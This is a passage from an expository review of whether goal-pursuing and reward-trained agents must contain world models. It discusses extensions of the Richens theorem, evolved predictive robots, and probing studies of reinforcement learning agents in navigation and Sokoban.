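Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. They used a simpler procedure than the one in the proof, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures of different lengths.

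For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, and it stayed the same at greater depths. For agents trained on only 500 steps, it was still 0.155 at depth 600. Good average performance was enough for the procedure to work, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's worst-case assumption.

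According to an appendix, however, the agents were model-based: they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used them to work out which bet was better. The experiment therefore tests whether a researcher can recover a model from behavior, not whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one. The errors that remained at great depth probably came from the agents' own models, since more training reduced them but further lengthening the goals did not.

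Similarly, the theorem assumes an agent that is already competent at these goals and does not establish whether training on reward would produce one.

### Agents that act at random

Many reinforcement learning agents choose their actions partly at random, and the original proof does not cover them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to these agents, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two bets, pursue its choice as well as possible, and always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success. Nothing about the odds could be inferred from its choices. If the failure rate is below one half, the agent has to favor the better bet whenever the odds are lopsided enough.

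The guarantee is weaker for agents that can randomize than for deterministic ones. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for a deterministic agent. At depth 501, it is about 0.04, compared with 0.03.

Cifuentes also shows that the probabilities of an environment can be inferred from a deterministic agent's choices between much simpler goals. A goal such as "at most 7 of 10" is a long list of permitted sequences joined by "or". Cifuentes joins only two sequences at a time, a run of successes and a run of failures. An optimal forager would rather bet on A staying ripe ten times in a row (probability 0.028) than on it changing three times in a row (0.027), but would prefer two changes in a row (0.09) to the ten stays. These two choices place the chance of staying ripe between about 0.70 and 0.76. As the permitted depth n grows, the error shrinks in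 proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

Nayebi relaxes the assumption of competence in another way, by requiring low regret only on average over the test goals. The proof relies on a formula for the regret on a single bet. If the better side wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent takes the worse side with probability w, its regret as a fraction of the best possible result is w × 4m/(1 + 2m). For example, if the better side wins 80 percent of the time and the agent takes the worse side one time in ten, its regret is 7.5 percent. Mistakes near even odds add almost no regret and are weak evidence about what the agent has encoded, but an agent with low regret can make few mistakes on lopsided bets.

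This assumption is more realistic for trained agents, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Under the original theorem, the error shrinks toward zero as goals get deeper, for any failure rate below 1. Nayebi's bound on the average error can't fall below the average regret, because an agent with low average regret may have learned nothing about some transitions.

### Agents that cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when part of the environment is hidden from the agent. Cifuentes and Nayebi reach different answers because they assume different goals for the agent.

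Cifuentes still defines goals in terms of the true states, even if the agent can't observe them. Since there is no deadline, an agent that makes its opening bet and then wanders at random has the best possible chance of winning that bet. The original argument therefore still applies, even to a forager that sees nothing. Such a forager would have to bet correctly about a patch it can't perceive, and might never find out whether it had won. Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and notes that it would fail if the goals concerned only what the agent observes. A penalty for taking longer might also undermine it.

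Nayebi states the goals in terms of observations, which seems closer to what a real animal or robot faces. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and an event that might follow, such as "go to A and find food". The agent reports whether it expects the event, then carries out the actions, and succeeds if its prediction is right. An agent with low average regret must usually pick the more likely outcome in any test where the odds aren't close to even.

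But such fair bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. A forager that thinks food is at A with 54 percent probability makes the same bet as one that thinks so with 99 percent probability. Nayebi constructs two environments in which every fair bet has the same best answer even though the probabilities differ, so no number of fair bets could distinguish the two environments.

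The solution is to vary the odds, as the bush did in Wentworth's version. The researcher repeatedly has the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery, changing the lottery's known chance of winning each time. A forager with a 53.6 percent chance of food at A prefers A to any lottery with a lower chance and prefers any lottery with a higher chance to A. With 100 evenly spaced lotteries, the researcher's estimate is 0.54. With K lotteries, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret. If K is 1, the bound allows an error of one half even for a perfect agent, the same problem that fair bets have.

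Nayebi also proves that a competent agent needs memory. Suppose a forager sees the same thing every time it returns to its nest, but the chance of food at A is 0.8 after some days and 0.2 after others. If its memory doesn't distinguish these two histories, it must bet the same way after both. However it mixes its bets, its regret averages at least 37.5 percent over the two. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes them. Researchers have looked for this kind of belief-like memory in trained networks.

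The tests determine which distinctions the agent needs. If one answer is nearly always right, a constant policy does well, and the original good regulator theorem failed for this reason. If the tests form separate groups, the memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each group. If the right answer depends on a hidden regime, the memory must track the regime. Nayebi compares such a lasting variable to an emotion, which influences many decisions at once, but does not claim that the agent feels anything. Two agents that do well on the same tests and remember only what the tests require must have matching memories up to relabeling.

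### Models of only part of the world

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) limit the theorem to actions that a situation affords, meaning those likely to have their intended result there. They prove that an agent that plans well with these actions encodes a partial world model, which covers the afforded actions but need not cover others. For example, a robot doesn't need to know what would happen if it tried to pick up a block from across the room.

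The agent must come within a margin ζ of the best possible chance of success on most goals of depth up to n, but it may miss that margin on any one goal with probability δ. The typical error in the recovered probabilities is φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))). With ζ and δ both 0.1 and n = 100, φ is about 0.055, and the probability that an error exceeds 0.155 is at most 1.5 percent. This guarantee assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which may be optimistic because an agent that misunderstands one action could fail at every task involving it.

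The paper's experiments instead test whether partial models make planning easier. Khetarpal and colleagues used a large language model to predict the results of a simulated robot arm's actions. In a task with three blocks, a search that considered only afforded actions found a reward after an average of 2.75 simulations, while a search over all actions found none within its budget of four simulations. This is a practical reason for an agent to model only what it can use, but the researchers supplied the restriction, so the experiment is not evidence that agents develop partial models unaided.

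### Causes and counterfactuals

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that adapt to changes in the environment rather than to new goals. An agent that performs well under a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which specifies what influences what. Richens and colleagues later showed that adapting to these changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one fixed environment.

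Suppose birds usually sing at the ripe patch, and the environment's state includes both the ripeness and the singing. The transition probabilities specify how often the two will occur together after each action, which is all the forager needs to pursue any goal there. They don't specify whether the fruit attracts the birds or the birds ripen the fruit. If a farmer puts up a net that keeps the birds out, the forager needs to know which is true to predict whether the patch will still ripen.

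The transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge, since they give the effects of the agent's own actions, as long as choosing an action amounts to intervening in the world. Nayebi proves that they don't determine counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides each day's food. In one world, both patches have food on heads and neither has any on tails. In the other, A has food on heads and B has food on tails. Each patch provides food half the time in both worlds, so the transition probabilities are identical. But a forager that has just eaten at A would also have found food at B in the first world, and would have found none there in the second.

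### Whether the tasks already demand prediction

These theorems would be more relevant to instrumental acquisition if the agent's goals had little to do with prediction. Choosing between "at most 7 times" and "more than 7 times" is very close to answering a question about a probability. Cifuentes acknowledges that the agent needs only enough arithmetic to judge which event is more likely when it moves at random. In Nayebi's version, the agent's report has no effect on the environment, and the agent succeeds only if the report matches what happens. Rewarding that success amounts to rewarding accurate prediction.

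An agent can achieve goals made only of "eventually" steps without any model. In a finite environment where every state can be reached from every other and time is unlimited, an agent that acts at random will visit any list of states in the required order with probability 1, whatever the goal's depth. Depth alone therefore doesn't force an agent to encode anything. The test goals do, because they count outcomes over a fixed number of attempts and make the agent commit in advance.

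The theorems also conflict with Brooks when an agent must commit to a choice. A forager that could try patch A ten times before committing wouldn't need to know the 0.7 beforehand, because it could use the world as its model. It needs the number only if its first move is binding. Brooks's position remains plausible for agents that can easily check the world again and correct their mistakes, but it is much weaker for agents that must choose before they can observe.

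Some natural tasks require such commitments. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or go to find an engineer. To choose well, it has to judge which is more likely to succeed. A single choice reveals only that comparison, and determining the probabilities would require a range of choices with different odds. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient, but they leave identifying them to future work.

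They also suggest that an animal would need a world model if it had to solve tasks like these at the first attempt because failure could kill it. They think this could explain how planning and related abilities evolved without any special pressure from social life or scarce resources. The argument is sound if animals were selected for achieving a wide range of goals in the same environment. It doesn't apply to a gut bacterium that handles one recurring sequence of sugars, and nobody has measured how wide a range of goals animals face.

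Even where the theorems apply, the agent may store the information in a lookup table, like the tic-tac-toe program described earlier. A forager can pass the ten-visit test with an eleven-entry table that lists the bet "more" for thresholds 0 to 6 and "at most" for 7 to 10. The table encodes the estimate 0.65, but a forager that has only this table can't use the estimate to plan a route. An agent that handled every goal of depth n could hardly rely on a table, because the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n. It would have to compute its answers from something more compact, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This last step assumes limited storage, which the theorems about goals don't. Wentworth's result limits how much the agent remembers between two moments, but not the size of its policy.

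## Predictive models in simulated evolution

The theorems leave open whether selection for success would produce a competent agent, and what its predictor would look like. Researchers can study both questions with a genetic algorithm, which scores each network in a population on a task, keeps the best ones and copies them with small random changes to their connection weights. After many generations, the researchers examine the best networks.

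### Robots that drive blind

One way to test whether a robot has a usable predictor is to cut off its sensory input. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005) did this in *Internal simulation of perception* with simulated Khepera robots, two-wheeled machines about 55 millimeters across.

In the researchers' first experiments, the robot had eight proximity sensors and a recurrent network, which feeds some of its activity back to itself at the next step. Selection favored robots that followed a corridor without collisions and accurately predicted their next sensor readings. The researchers then replaced the real readings with the robot's own predictions for ten steps at a time. A typical robot twice failed to start a turn in time and once turned the wrong way. The sensors had a range of only about one robot width, so the front ones became active only just before a collision. Predicting no change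 in the front sensors was therefore nearly always right, and the robots evolved to do so, even though the rare changes mattered most for steering.

Ziemke and colleagues then dropped accuracy from the score. They gave the robot a sensor that could see rods about 30 centimeters away, and put it in a loop of four corridors with a rod at the end of each. They first evolved a steering module that used the real sensor readings. Its score at each step was v(left) + v(right) − |v(left) − v(right)|, where v is wheel speed, which rewards driving fast and straight. Next they evolved a second module, whose output replaced the sensor readings while the robot drove. This module was scored by the same formula, so its output only had to produce good driving.

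One of the robots drove blind for more than 100 steps, completing a full lap with four well-timed turns. Yet Ziemke and colleagues never found a module whose invented readings looked like the real ones. When this robot could see, the rod leaving its view switched off one hidden unit, and the robot turned. When it drove blind, that unit stayed on and two others controlled the turns. No rod is in sight during a turn, so the real readings stay the same for several steps and can't be used to tell how long the turn has lasted. The invented readings kept changing, so they could work as a counter.

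These readings carry information about when the next turn is due, so they count as a predictive model in the broad sense. But they are closer to a timer for one track than to a forecast of what the robot would see. The two sets of experiments also used different sensors and tracks, so the change in scoring may not be the only reason the robots in the second set drove better.

Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi (2011), in *Evolution of a predictive internal model in an embodied and situated agent*, evolved simulated robots to perform a periodic behavior that depended on context. When sensory input was temporarily unavailable, the robots generated their own and behaved almost as before, and they switched back smoothly when the real input returned. Analysis of some of the best robots showed that they anticipated functional properties of the next sensory state rather than its exact values. For example,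 a robot that turns left at walls would need to anticipate when it is time to turn, but not its exact distance from the wall. Gigliotta and colleagues suggest that internal models may have evolved to guide behavior and only later taken on other cognitive functions.

### An agent that must fill in the gaps

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, made missing input a regular part of training. Their agent has two networks. One is the policy, and the other, which they call the world model, takes an observation and an action and produces a substitute for the next observation. Each step goes as follows:

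1. The policy chooses an action based on its current observation, and the real environment moves to its next state.
2. With probability p, the agent sees the real observation of that state.
3. Otherwise, the world model produces a substitute from the action and the previous observation, which may itself be a substitute. The policy has no way to tell the difference.
4. The agent receives a reward for what happened in the real environment.

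The training algorithm tries many random variations of both networks' weights and shifts the weights toward the variations that earned more reward. With p at 10 percent, the agent acts on an average of nine substitutes between real observations, and it loses reward when a substitute misleads the policy. The algorithm never compares a substitute with the real observation, so this loss of reward is the only pressure on the world model to predict.

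The first task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart and then balance it. Training ran for 10,000 generations, with 384 variations in each and 16 trials per variation. The agent could do the task when p was 10 percent, but succeeded only about half the time when p was 5 percent.

To find out what the world model had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained a new policy entirely inside it and then tested that policy on the real cart. The world models that worked best came from agents that had seen the real cart on about 3 to 5 percent of time steps. Many of the new policies could swing up the real pole and balance it briefly. When the agent saw the real cart more often, it did not need a world model and none developed. Some of the world models trained on reward gave better policies than a network of the same size trained to predict the next observation, though this advantage disappeared when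 the network trained on prediction was ten times as wide. A small network may do better if it uses its limited capacity for what the policy needs.

The errors also depended on what the policy needed. In one world model, the pole came to rest at a slant instead of upright. Near the upright position, the policy can balance the pole with only an occasional real observation, so greater accuracy there earns little reward. Freeman and colleagues illustrate how little accuracy balancing takes by designing a controller for a pole with randomly chosen dynamics. That controller will often balance the real pole.

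In a second task, the agent moved around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding fires, and could see a five-by-five block of squares. A perfect predictor would shift the view by one square whenever the agent moved. Freeman and colleagues tried a convolutional network, which applies the same small calculation at every square. A typical one learned the shift only for moves down or right, which was enough to do well. A fully connected network with almost nine times as many weights scored somewhat lower, and its outputs had no recognizable relation to the next view. The policy could still use them, much as a recurrent network uses its memory. An agent that receives few observations can therefore do well without forecasting the next one, and whether it produces recognizable forecasts depends partly on the design of the network.

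The third task was a car-racing game. The researchers had already trained a network to reconstruct images, and it compressed each frame into 16 numbers, so the agent's vision did not come from reward alone. The agent could drive around the track even with 70 percent of the frames withheld. Its world model anticipated upcoming curves and small movements of the car relative to the road. But it tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view, and it sometimes predicted a nonexistent turn until a real frame corrected it.

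Reward can clearly produce a predictor without a prediction loss. But the researchers supplied a network whose output had the format of an observation, and they made the policy depend on that output. Withholding observations also made the task close to prediction, as the bets do in the theorems. This condition has a parallel in nature, since an animal also has to act when its prey runs behind a tree.

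### Evolving vision, memory and control together

The compressed images came from a 2018 design by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In that design, a vision network learns to reconstruct images and a memory network learns to predict the next compressed image. Only a small controller learns from reward. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (Risi and Stanley, 2019) kept all three parts but evolved their more than one million weights together, using only the score in the same racing game.

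Risi and Stanley used a population of 200 and kept the better half each generation. After 1,200 generations, the best network averaged 903 on 100 new tracks, with a standard deviation of 72. The original design had averaged 906, with a standard deviation of 21. The game counts as solved at 900. When they evolved only the controller and left the vision and memory networks random, the agents did not learn to drive.

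A separate network could learn to redraw the track from the evolved vision network's output but not from a random one's, which is good evidence that the vision network had learned something. The evidence that the memory predicted anything is weaker. Its average activity moved further from its usual level near corners, but this could happen because the view changes more there. The paper also lists a score of 870 for the original design with a random, untrained memory, and 788 with no memory. An untrained memory provided about 70 percent of the gain from a trained one, although scores varied widely between tracks. In this game, most of the benefit seems to come from having some record of the recent past, whether or not the network has learned to predict from it.

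Risi and Stanley (2020), in *Deep Innovation Protection*, tried the approach on a three-dimensional game in which monsters throw fireballs and the agent dodges left or right. The agent scores one point for each frame it survives, up to 2,100, and an average score of 750 counts as solving the game. The simple genetic algorithm failed. Risi and Stanley argue that a mutation that improves vision also changes the signals the controller has adapted to, so the score drops at first and selection discards the mutation before the controller can adjust.

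To fix this, they gave each network an age, which rises by one each generation and resets to zero when a mutation changes the vision or memory. If two networks score equally well, selection favors the younger one. With this protection, the agents survived for an average of 824 frames over ten runs of evolution, with a standard deviation of 492.

The state of the memory distinguished situations that called for moving left from those that called for moving right, which the vision network's output alone did not. The memory's activity also departed from its average when a fireball was on course to hit the agent, and seemed not to respond to fireballs that would miss. This activity carries information about a future outcome and is better evidence of prediction than the activity near corners, but the evidence comes from a few example sequences. A fireball's position in the current view may also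 reveal where it is heading, and Risi and Stanley did not alter the memory to test whether the agent would dodge a fireball that wasn't there.

### Predictable is not the same as predictive

Kwon and Choe (2008), in *Internal State Predictability as an Evolutionary Precursor of Self-Awareness and Agency*, measured how predictable a network's own activity is. They evolved about 130 recurrent networks to balance a pole on a cart that could move in any direction on a flat surface. Each network had three hidden units and received the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. A network succeeded if it kept the pole up for more than 5,000 steps of 10 milliseconds.

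For each controller that successfully balanced the pole, the researchers trained a separate network to forecast each hidden unit's next value from its last four. They counted a forecast as correct if its error was within 10 percent of the unit's range. On average, 95.6 percent of forecasts were correct for the ten most predictable controllers, compared with 31.7 percent for the ten least predictable. Both groups had balanced the pole equally well during evolution, when it started about 0.6 degrees off vertical in each direction. The more predictable controllers did better when it started about 4 degrees off in one direction and 3 in the other.

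This is weak evidence of a predictive model because the researchers' network did the forecasting. Something can be easy to predict without making predictions itself, like a clock's pendulum. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2019) also point out in *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* that the result doesn't show whether the controllers predict anything about their environment. Steady internal signals may simply make a controller more robust. A better test would be to train a probe to read the pole's future position from the hidden units, and compare its accuracy with that of a probe that sees only the current inputs.

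Evolution can also produce agents that don't use prediction even where it would work perfectly. *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli* (2022) describes simulated robots evolved to approach a light, although their motors also stimulated their light sensors. Each robot's network was capable of predicting this interference from the motor commands and subtracting it. Instead, the evolved robots moved in ways that avoided or shaped the interference, and some took advantage of it. Unlike the robots that drove blind, they never lost contact with the light, so they could keep correcting their course as Brooks proposed.

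### Practice at predicting

An agent may also learn to predict during its life even when selection depends only on another ability. In the simulations in *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (Nolfi, Elman and Parisi, 1994), agents searched for food on a grid, sensing the angle and distance to the nearest piece. Selection depended only on how well they found food. During its life, each agent also predicted where the food would appear after its next movement, and a standard learning algorithm adjusted its weights to reduce the error. Its offspring inherited the weights it was born with, plus mutations, but nothing it had learned.

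Average food-finding improved more over the generations with this practice than without it, although the best agents did not benefit. After the first few generations, agents also got better at finding food during their lives. Later generations predicted no better at birth than the first, but they learned to predict better from the same experience. Selection for finding food had therefore also favored starting weights that made prediction easier to learn, a simple case of an outer loop shaping what an inner learner acquires.

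Nolfi and colleagues explain this benefit by arguing that selection keeps starting weights from which changes that improve prediction also tend to improve food-finding. But later simulations found a similar benefit when agents practiced a task unrelated to the one they were selected for. Mutations move an agent's weights away from settings that worked for its parent, and practicing another task can happen to move them partway back. The benefit therefore doesn't show that prediction in particular was useful.

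A student project by Nayak and Fox, *Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, tried to repeat the result with simulated robots that collected pucks in a circular arena. Each generation had 20 robots, and each robot lived for three minutes. Over 50 generations, the best robots that did not practice predicting collected an average of 10.1 pucks, compared with 8.9 for the best that did. The population averages did not differ significantly over the whole run. Later generations of the practicing robots did not learn to predict any faster than earlier ones.

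Nayak and Fox evolved one population of robots with learning and another without it. They then switched learning off for the best robot from the first population and on for the best robot from the second, and both did much worse. Learning to predict kept changing the hidden layer that also drove the motors, so it could spoil an inherited strategy that already worked. The comparison is weak evidence against the original result, because they ran it only once and repeated software crashes limited its length. It does show that learning to predict can interfere with a task when both use the same weights.

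### Selecting only for prediction

*Evolving Prediction Machines* (Hamann, 2014) reversed the usual experiment by rewarding agents for prediction rather than for any particular behavior. Twenty simulated agents moved around a ring. At each step an agent could keep going or reverse direction, but could not stop. Each agent had four sensors, two on each side, that detected whether any other agent was within a given range. It also had an action network that set its direction and a prediction network that forecast its four sensor readings for the next step. All agents in a trial had the same pair of networks. Fitness was the average number of correct forecasts out of four.

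No behavior earned fitness directly, but four kinds emerged over 30 generations. In some runs the agents spread out or gathered in clusters, staying in place by constantly reversing. In others they moved in groups, like a flock, or circled the ring without reacting to one another. The behaviors depended on how crowded the ring was. Hamann ran evolution 200 times for each of ten ring lengths. The median score of the best agents was 3.68 on the most crowded ring, where most sensors nearly always detected a neighbor, and 3.64 on the emptiest, where most detected nothing. It fell to 3.33 at a medium density, where the readings changed more often.

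An agent scored on its predictions can raise its score by forecasting better or by acting in ways that make its sensor readings easier to forecast. For instance, agents in a cluster that stays in place get nearly constant readings. Selection therefore acted indirectly on the action network, through its effect on what the prediction network had to predict. Prediction was the outer objective and flocking was instrumental to it, but someone who saw only the flock could easily conclude that selection had rewarded flocking itself.

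This makes the two objectives hard to separate in any agent that chooses its own inputs. One remedy would be to fix the action network before evolving the prediction network, so that only better forecasts could raise the score. Ziemke and colleagues evolved their steering module first, which kept the robots from adopting a more predictable way of driving. Even then, selection would improve forecasts only for situations the fixed behavior leads to.

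## What reinforcement learning produces from reward alone

Unlike the genetic algorithms in the previous section, most reinforcement learning algorithms calculate a gradient, which indicates how to change each connection weight to improve the result. In a recurrent network, the calculation also runs back through earlier time steps, so the reward on one day can change the weights that determined how the network stored information the day before.

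### How reward shapes memory

On its second day, the forager that can't see which patch is ripe finds food half the time if it picks a patch at random, but 63 percent of the time if it follows the stay-or-switch rule. Because its weights start out random, its memory will probably be slightly different after a day with food than after a day without. When that difference leads it to choose the better patch, it tends to eat more. The gradient then strengthens the connections that produced the difference and those that responded to it. After many days, its memory differs clearly between the two outcomes.

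Policy gradient methods work like this, by making actions more probable when they lead to more reward than usual. Other methods train the network to estimate value. The most common one, temporal difference learning, compares the estimate V(t) at one step with the reward that follows and the estimate at the next step:

δ = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

It then changes each weight in proportion to this error and to the weight's influence on V(t). Such a network is explicitly trained to predict, but only to predict future reward. If it also comes to track ripeness, it does so because tracking ripeness helps it predict reward.

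Training a policy and training a value estimate place different demands on memory. With one day left, a forager that is 56 percent sure of B and one that is 86 percent sure should both go to B, so a policy can treat them alike, but a value estimate has to distinguish them because their chances of food are 54 and 72 percent. Foragers with opposite beliefs can have equal values, as in the earlier example, but need different actions, so only a policy has to distinguish them. A network that estimates a separate value for each action, known as a Q-function, has to make both distinctions.

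### Beliefs in a network that only estimates value

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on a task that other researchers had given to mice. A drop of liquid arrives between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds after an odor, except on 10 percent of trials, when nothing comes. The longer the wait, the less likely the drop is to come. An ideal observer would maintain a belief over 25 hidden states, which combine the type of wait with the time elapsed.

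Each network had 50 hidden units, received only the odors and rewards, and learned to output a single number, the value. The weighted sums of the units' activity that came closest to the 25 beliefs explained 67 percent of the variation in the beliefs after training, compared with 41 percent before. In an easier version of the task, where the drop always came, the figures were 61 and 38 percent.

The 41 percent came from networks that had learned nothing, so recovering a quantity with a probe does not prove that a network learned to represent it. A random recurrent network holds fading traces of its recent inputs, and a trained readout can compute many quantities from them. Hennig and colleagues also tested random networks in which they carefully chose the scale of the weights and trained only the final value readout. Some of these networks estimated value nearly as well as fully trained ones,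 and probes could recover the beliefs from their activity too.

The timing of the activity separated the trained networks from the random ones more reliably. For an ideal observer, an odor remains relevant for up to 2.8 seconds, the longest possible wait for a drop. A drop remains relevant for 2 seconds, the shortest possible gap before the next odor. An odor should therefore affect the memory for longer than a drop does, and it did in every trained network. In the best of the random networks, both effects lasted about 40 seconds.

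This evidence is of the second grade because it comes from reading activations, though the timing test makes it stronger than a probe score alone. It does not show that the value estimate depends on the belief-like activity. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two hidden units could estimate value accurately, though their activity resembled beliefs much less. The larger networks apparently kept more information about the hidden states than the task required.

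The result also affects how to interpret experiments on animals. The mice's dopamine neurons respond less to the drop after a longer wait if it always comes, but more if it sometimes fails to come. Researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that the brain computes beliefs and then estimates value from them. The errors δ of the trained networks followed the same pattern, so a brain could produce it by learning value directly.

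### Measuring the shared information

In the odor task, nothing the network does affects what happens next. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied agents whose actions do affect what happens next. In one of their tasks, a T-shaped maze, a sign at the start shows whether treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember this while walking down a 50-step corridor. The agents learned a Q-function, using five designs of recurrent memory.

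The researchers measured the mutual information between the agent's memory and the correct belief. They estimated it with a separate neural network, which can detect information that a linear probe would miss. An agent that always knows its exact state in this maze has 6.67 bits of information. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Across the different designs and stages of training, information and reward correlated at 0.82. The correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other tests, which included a longer maze and a mountain hike in which the agent senses only a noisy reading of its altitude.

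Only one of the 6.67 bits concerns the treasure, and the rest give the agent's position in the corridor. If the agent can recognize the junction on arrival, it could choose its actions with that one bit rather than the 5 measured. Estimating value also requires the position, because future reward loses 2 percent of its value with each step. The treasure is worth 4 on arrival but only about 1.5 from 50 steps away. Much of the measured information may therefore come from training the network to estimate value.

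Reward and information both rise during training, so their correlation does not prove that one causes the other. As a further test, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the memory's information about these variables fell while its information about the maze rose. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. But with four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze, partly because there was more to know about them.

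The memory also became more informative about the belief when the agent moved at random, though less so than when it followed its own policy. This is again evidence of the second grade. Lambrechts and colleagues left the study of agents trained by policy gradient to future work, but expected similar results.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents couldn't see or feel walls. They received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, and could step forward 25 centimeters, turn 10 degrees or stop. Their memory was a general-purpose recurrent network with nothing like a grid or map built in.

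After about 2 billion steps of training, the agents reached the goal in 95 percent of trials in houses they had never visited. Their routes were 63 percent as efficient as the shortest ones, counting failures as zero. A simple hand-programmed agent that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46 percent on the same efficiency measure, even though it was told the better way around each wall.

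The trained agents relied heavily on memory. When their memory of everything before the current step was erased, they almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 meters of walking. A linear probe also detected with 98 percent accuracy whether the agent had just hit something, although the agent had no collision sensor. The agent could infer a collision when a step forward moved it less than usual.

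To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent finish a trip and copied its final memory into a second agent, which then made the same trip. The second agent's efficiency was 85 percent, 13 points higher than when it started with a blank memory or with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same route. The copied memory worked equally well for the return trip. The second agent skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes cut through space the first had never crossed.

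The transplant is closer to a probe than to an intervention, because the second agent learned to use memories of this kind during its own training. Its success shows that the first agent's memory contains useful information about the layout, but not that the first agent used that information. Erasing the memory does show that the first agent needed some part of it, without identifying which part.

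A separate network learned to draw floor plans from the memory. Its plans overlapped the real ones by an average of 32.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent when the memory came from an untrained network. Detours were harder to recover than the rest of the route, so the agent seems to remember more of what matters for reaching the goal.

Such a map counts as a predictive model in the broad sense, because it carries information about which movements a wall will block. Li and colleagues regard it as a representation of the world's state rather than of the effects of actions. A second agent with a copied memory and no information about its position could often complete trips of up to 5 meters by keeping track of its own movements, which is some evidence that the map supports more than a representation of state. But the researchers could predict the first agent's future position from its memory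 better than chance only over short periods, such as ten steps. They point out that an agent would not have taken a route if it knew it would have to turn back.

Two further experiments suggest when maps emerge. Agents trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, memorized the shortest routes and failed completely in other houses. When agents had a depth camera, a floor plan was easier to recover from their memory than from an untrained network's by one measure, but harder by another. An agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it, which fits Brooks's view that the world can serve as its own model.

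The training signal was also more informative than "reward alone" suggests. At each step, the reward depended on how much closer the agent had come to the goal along the shortest walkable route, so the designers needed a map of the house to calculate it. The algorithm was a policy gradient method, but the same network also learned to estimate value. The Sokoban agents described next also learned both a policy and a value estimate, so these experiments can't separate the effects of the policy gradient from those of value estimation. The agents that Freeman and colleagues trained by random variation, described in the previous section, had no value estimate and are clearer evidence on that point.

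### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. The whole board is visible and every move is deterministic, so an agent does not need a belief state, but it does need to anticipate the consequences of its moves.

Bush and colleagues trained an agent on 250 million steps of Sokoban. It earned 1 point for each box pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing, and lost a little with each step. The agent used a design called DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC agents have no separate model of the game, yet in Sokoban they outperform MuZero, which learns a model and plans with it. The network's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates this memory three times before each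 move.

The researchers guessed that an agent planning in this game would track, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left or right, or "never" if the event doesn't happen. They let the agent play 3,000 games, labeled every square with what happened later, and trained linear probes to predict the labels. They then tested the probes on 1,000 new games.

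Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. They averaged this score over the five answers. The scores below are for the middle layer.

| What the probe predicts | Squares it sees | Score from activations | Score from the raw board |
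|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 × 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 3 × 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square comparison is uneven because one square of the raw board gives no information about nearby walls or boxes. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still wide. Using more of the activations improves the result only slightly, which also suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

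Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent instead stores a list of its next ten moves. Probes that read a whole layer, with 64 times as many parameters, predicted those moves only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan as a set of arrows on the board rather than as a sequence of moves.

The researchers read the probes after each update and could follow a plan as it formed. Several routes grew at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box and target. Within a few updates, the plan changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the agent initially planned routes for two boxes to the same target, then redirected one.

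### Changing the plan

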